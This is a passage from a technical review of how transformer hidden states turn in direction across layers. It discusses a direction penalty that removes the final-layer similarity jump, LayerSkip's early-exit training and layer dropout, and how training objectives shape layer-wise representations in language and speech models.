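| Similarity to the final layer at layer L−1, standard | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Similarity to the final layer at layer L−1, with penalty | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A jump rate of 0 means that the last layer turns the states no more than the layer before it does.

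When Shibata and colleagues repeated the smallest pair of models with ten random seeds, the average gain in task score was 0.41 points instead of 1.0, and the penalised model did worse in three of the ten pairs. The standard model's score ranged from 47.3 to 48.5 across seeds, so the gains of 0.4 and 0.6 in the larger models, each from a single pair, could be partly due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the penalty removed the jump without making the models worse.

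The penalty also moved some of the turning to earlier layers. In the largest model, the last layer turned the average state by about 32° under standard training and by about 5° with the penalty, and layers 27 to 29 also turned it less. Most earlier layers turned it slightly more, such as layer 14, which went from 22° to 23°. Shibata and colleagues interpret this as the middle layers contributing more.

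The penalised models also had lower prediction loss than the standard ones when stopped at any middle layer. The penalty contains no information about the right answer, so this result counts against a general version of Jiang and colleagues' guess that aligning directions does not make the intermediate states more useful. The two experiments differ in many ways, though, including the type of model and which layers the penalty compares.

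The penalty's effect on the rest of the similarity curve depends on the directions of the updates, which cannot be determined from the displacements. If the smallest model's updates were orthogonal to one another, the penalty would raise similarity to the final layer from 0.38 to 0.63 at layer 6 and from 0.58 to 0.90 at layer 9. The curve would then climb through the middle of the network and level off, instead of jumping at the end.

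Shibata and colleagues did not test whether similarity rises monotonically, but their figures limit how far it could fall near the end. For a token with exactly the average displacements of the largest model, similarity to the final layer could fall by up to 0.12 between layers 28 and 29 under standard training. With the penalty, the last two layers turn the token by only 7° and 5°, so its similarity could fall by at most 0.003.

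Uniform weights (α = 0) had the most striking effect. In the smallest model, every layer turned the states by a smaller angle than in the standard model, and the first layer's angle fell from 61° to 20°. The average task score was 48.3, no worse than the standard model's 47.5. Part of the higher similarity may come from a shared component, since a large constant vector in every state would also reduce these angles. Even so, networks with the same architecture and similar performance can differ greatly in how far their states turn.

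This weakens Lee's argument that the loss at the final layer guides the intermediate layers towards the final representation. The standard loss may have some such effect, but it left similarity at layer L−1 at 0.74 in a model that could have reached 0.99 without performing worse.

### Why LayerSkip still jumps

LayerSkip, the Llama model trained to predict from every layer, still had a final-layer jump of 4.62. This is surprising if a loss at every layer pulls all the states towards the same directions. Shibata and colleagues describe the model as having an additional classifier at each layer, which would explain the jump, but its developers report using the model's own final normalisation and unembedding at every layer.

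In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tried to make models usable when they stop at an early layer. In one example from Llama 1 7B, the top prediction for a token was "range" as early as layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". The model needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to reach its final prediction for each token in that example.

Their training recipe has two parts. Layer dropout skips randomly chosen layers, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum, usually 10%, at the last. This makes the model less dependent on its late layers. The early-exit loss then adds a cross-entropy loss at intermediate layers, as aligned training does, but with three differences that weaken its effect on direction:

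- The weights favour late layers more strongly. In the version with 8 billion parameters, layer 16 of 32 has about 15% of the last layer's weight.
- In most of the experiments, each intermediate layer's loss is active only once every R steps, with R between 8 and 39. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying all the losses at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate.
- The larger models had already finished ordinary pretraining, so they probably had a jump before the new loss began. The 8-billion-parameter model then trained on another 419 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its original training data.

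The intermediate layers improved but still predicted much worse than the last one. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text at layer 16 fell from 110,000 to 12.2, compared with 5.38 at layer 32, the last layer. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model answered 4.6% of questions correctly from layer 16 and 27.5% from layer 32. The late layers therefore still had a lot to change, and some of that change could come at the very end.

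A loss on predictions also constrains direction only indirectly, because states that point in very different directions can lead to the same prediction. If the last layer turned one such state into another, it would produce a large jump in similarity with almost no change in the loss. Shibata and colleagues' penalty acts on the angle itself, so it would discourage that turn. Nobody seems to have tested which of these explanations accounts for LayerSkip's jump.

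Elhoushi and colleagues also tracked the middle layer of a 24-layer model while training it from scratch. Under ordinary training, perplexity fell at the last layer but rose drastically at layer 12. The early-exit loss prevented this rise, and layer dropout reduced it. They conclude that the embeddings at different layers start out close together and diverge as training progresses. They measured predictions, not cosine similarity, but their result agrees with the finding that the jump grows during training. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the final loss gradually pulls the middle layers towards the final answer.

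Layer dropout can have a similar effect without an added loss term. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) compares language models pretrained with and without it. Stopping even one layer early significantly worsened the prediction loss in models trained without dropout, while the loss held steady over several of the last layers in models trained with it, except under one dropout schedule. This is plausible because skipping a layer during training passes its input straight to the next layer, which then has to work with states from different depths. In image models, Jacobs and colleagues found that more skipping made the layers more similar in direction.

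### Predicting different things

The training task also affects how hidden states change with depth. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer separately on three tasks, using the same data and initial weights. One version encoded English sentences for translation, one predicted the next word, and one filled in masked words, as BERT does.

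They measured the change between neighbouring layers with a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of each layer's coordinates that correlate best across tokens. CCA gives the same result if a layer rotates or stretches all of its states in the same way, so it can miss changes in direction that the cosine would detect. By this measure, the change shrank at every layer in the translation model, but not in the other two models. Differences between tasks were much larger than differences between random initialisations of the same task.

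Voita and colleagues also estimated how much information each state contained about the token it started from. In the next-word model, this information declined with depth while information about the next word grew. The translation model lost much less, since its decoder still needed that information to translate the word. In the masked-word model, the information declined and then recovered in the top two layers. They describe this model as first gathering context and then reconstructing the word.

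In Lee's BERT curve, similarity to the final layer started at only 0.09 and rose at every layer. This suggests that BERT's embeddings do not return to their starting direction, which would make the similarity start high, drop and rise again. If BERT also loses and recovers the identity of its tokens, it probably represents that identity in different directions at the end than at the start.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the training objective in speech models, using CCA to compare each transformer layer with the transformer's input. Models with the same kind of objective had similar curves, whatever their size or training data. In WavLM and HuBERT, which learn to predict the contents of one of their own intermediate layers, similarity to the input rose again in the final layers. In models that learn from matching text or images, it fell steadily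 with depth. An untrained model changed little from layer to layer, which suggests that training produced these patterns.

Two models in the same study, FaST-VGS and FaST-VGS+, come close to a controlled test of a contrastive loss, which trains a model to pick the correct match from a set of alternatives. Both learn to match speech with images, but the last four layers of FaST-VGS+ also learn from a contrastive loss on masked speech. The similarity curve of FaST-VGS+ differed from those of the other image-trained models, and the study attributes the difference to this extra loss.

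Similarity to the input and similarity to the final layer can rise at the same time, so a rise in the first does not contradict the monotone claim. For example, if a state starts at 0° in a plane, turns to 60° and ends at 40°, its similarity to the input goes from 1 to 0.50 to 0.77, while its similarity to the final state goes from 0.77 to 0.94 to 1.

A loss applied to one layer can also change the similarity pattern around that layer. *Fast Speech Foundation Model Distillation Using Interleaved Stacking* (2026) trains small speech models to imitate larger ones, partly by matching an intermediate layer. Cosine similarity was higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, and the early and late layers formed separate groups. In one version, training began with copies of some layers, which stayed similar to their originals. Layers 4 and 8 deviated slightly from this pattern,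 which the paper attributes to the position of the intermediate loss.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes research in which the only image models with their most useful representations in the middle layers, as language models often have, were autoregressive ones, which predict a picture piece by piece. The review takes this as a sign that the training objective matters more than the type of data. But the Bootleg study found a similar early peak in data2vec 2.0, which predicts the hidden states of masked patches, so other objectives can also have this effect.
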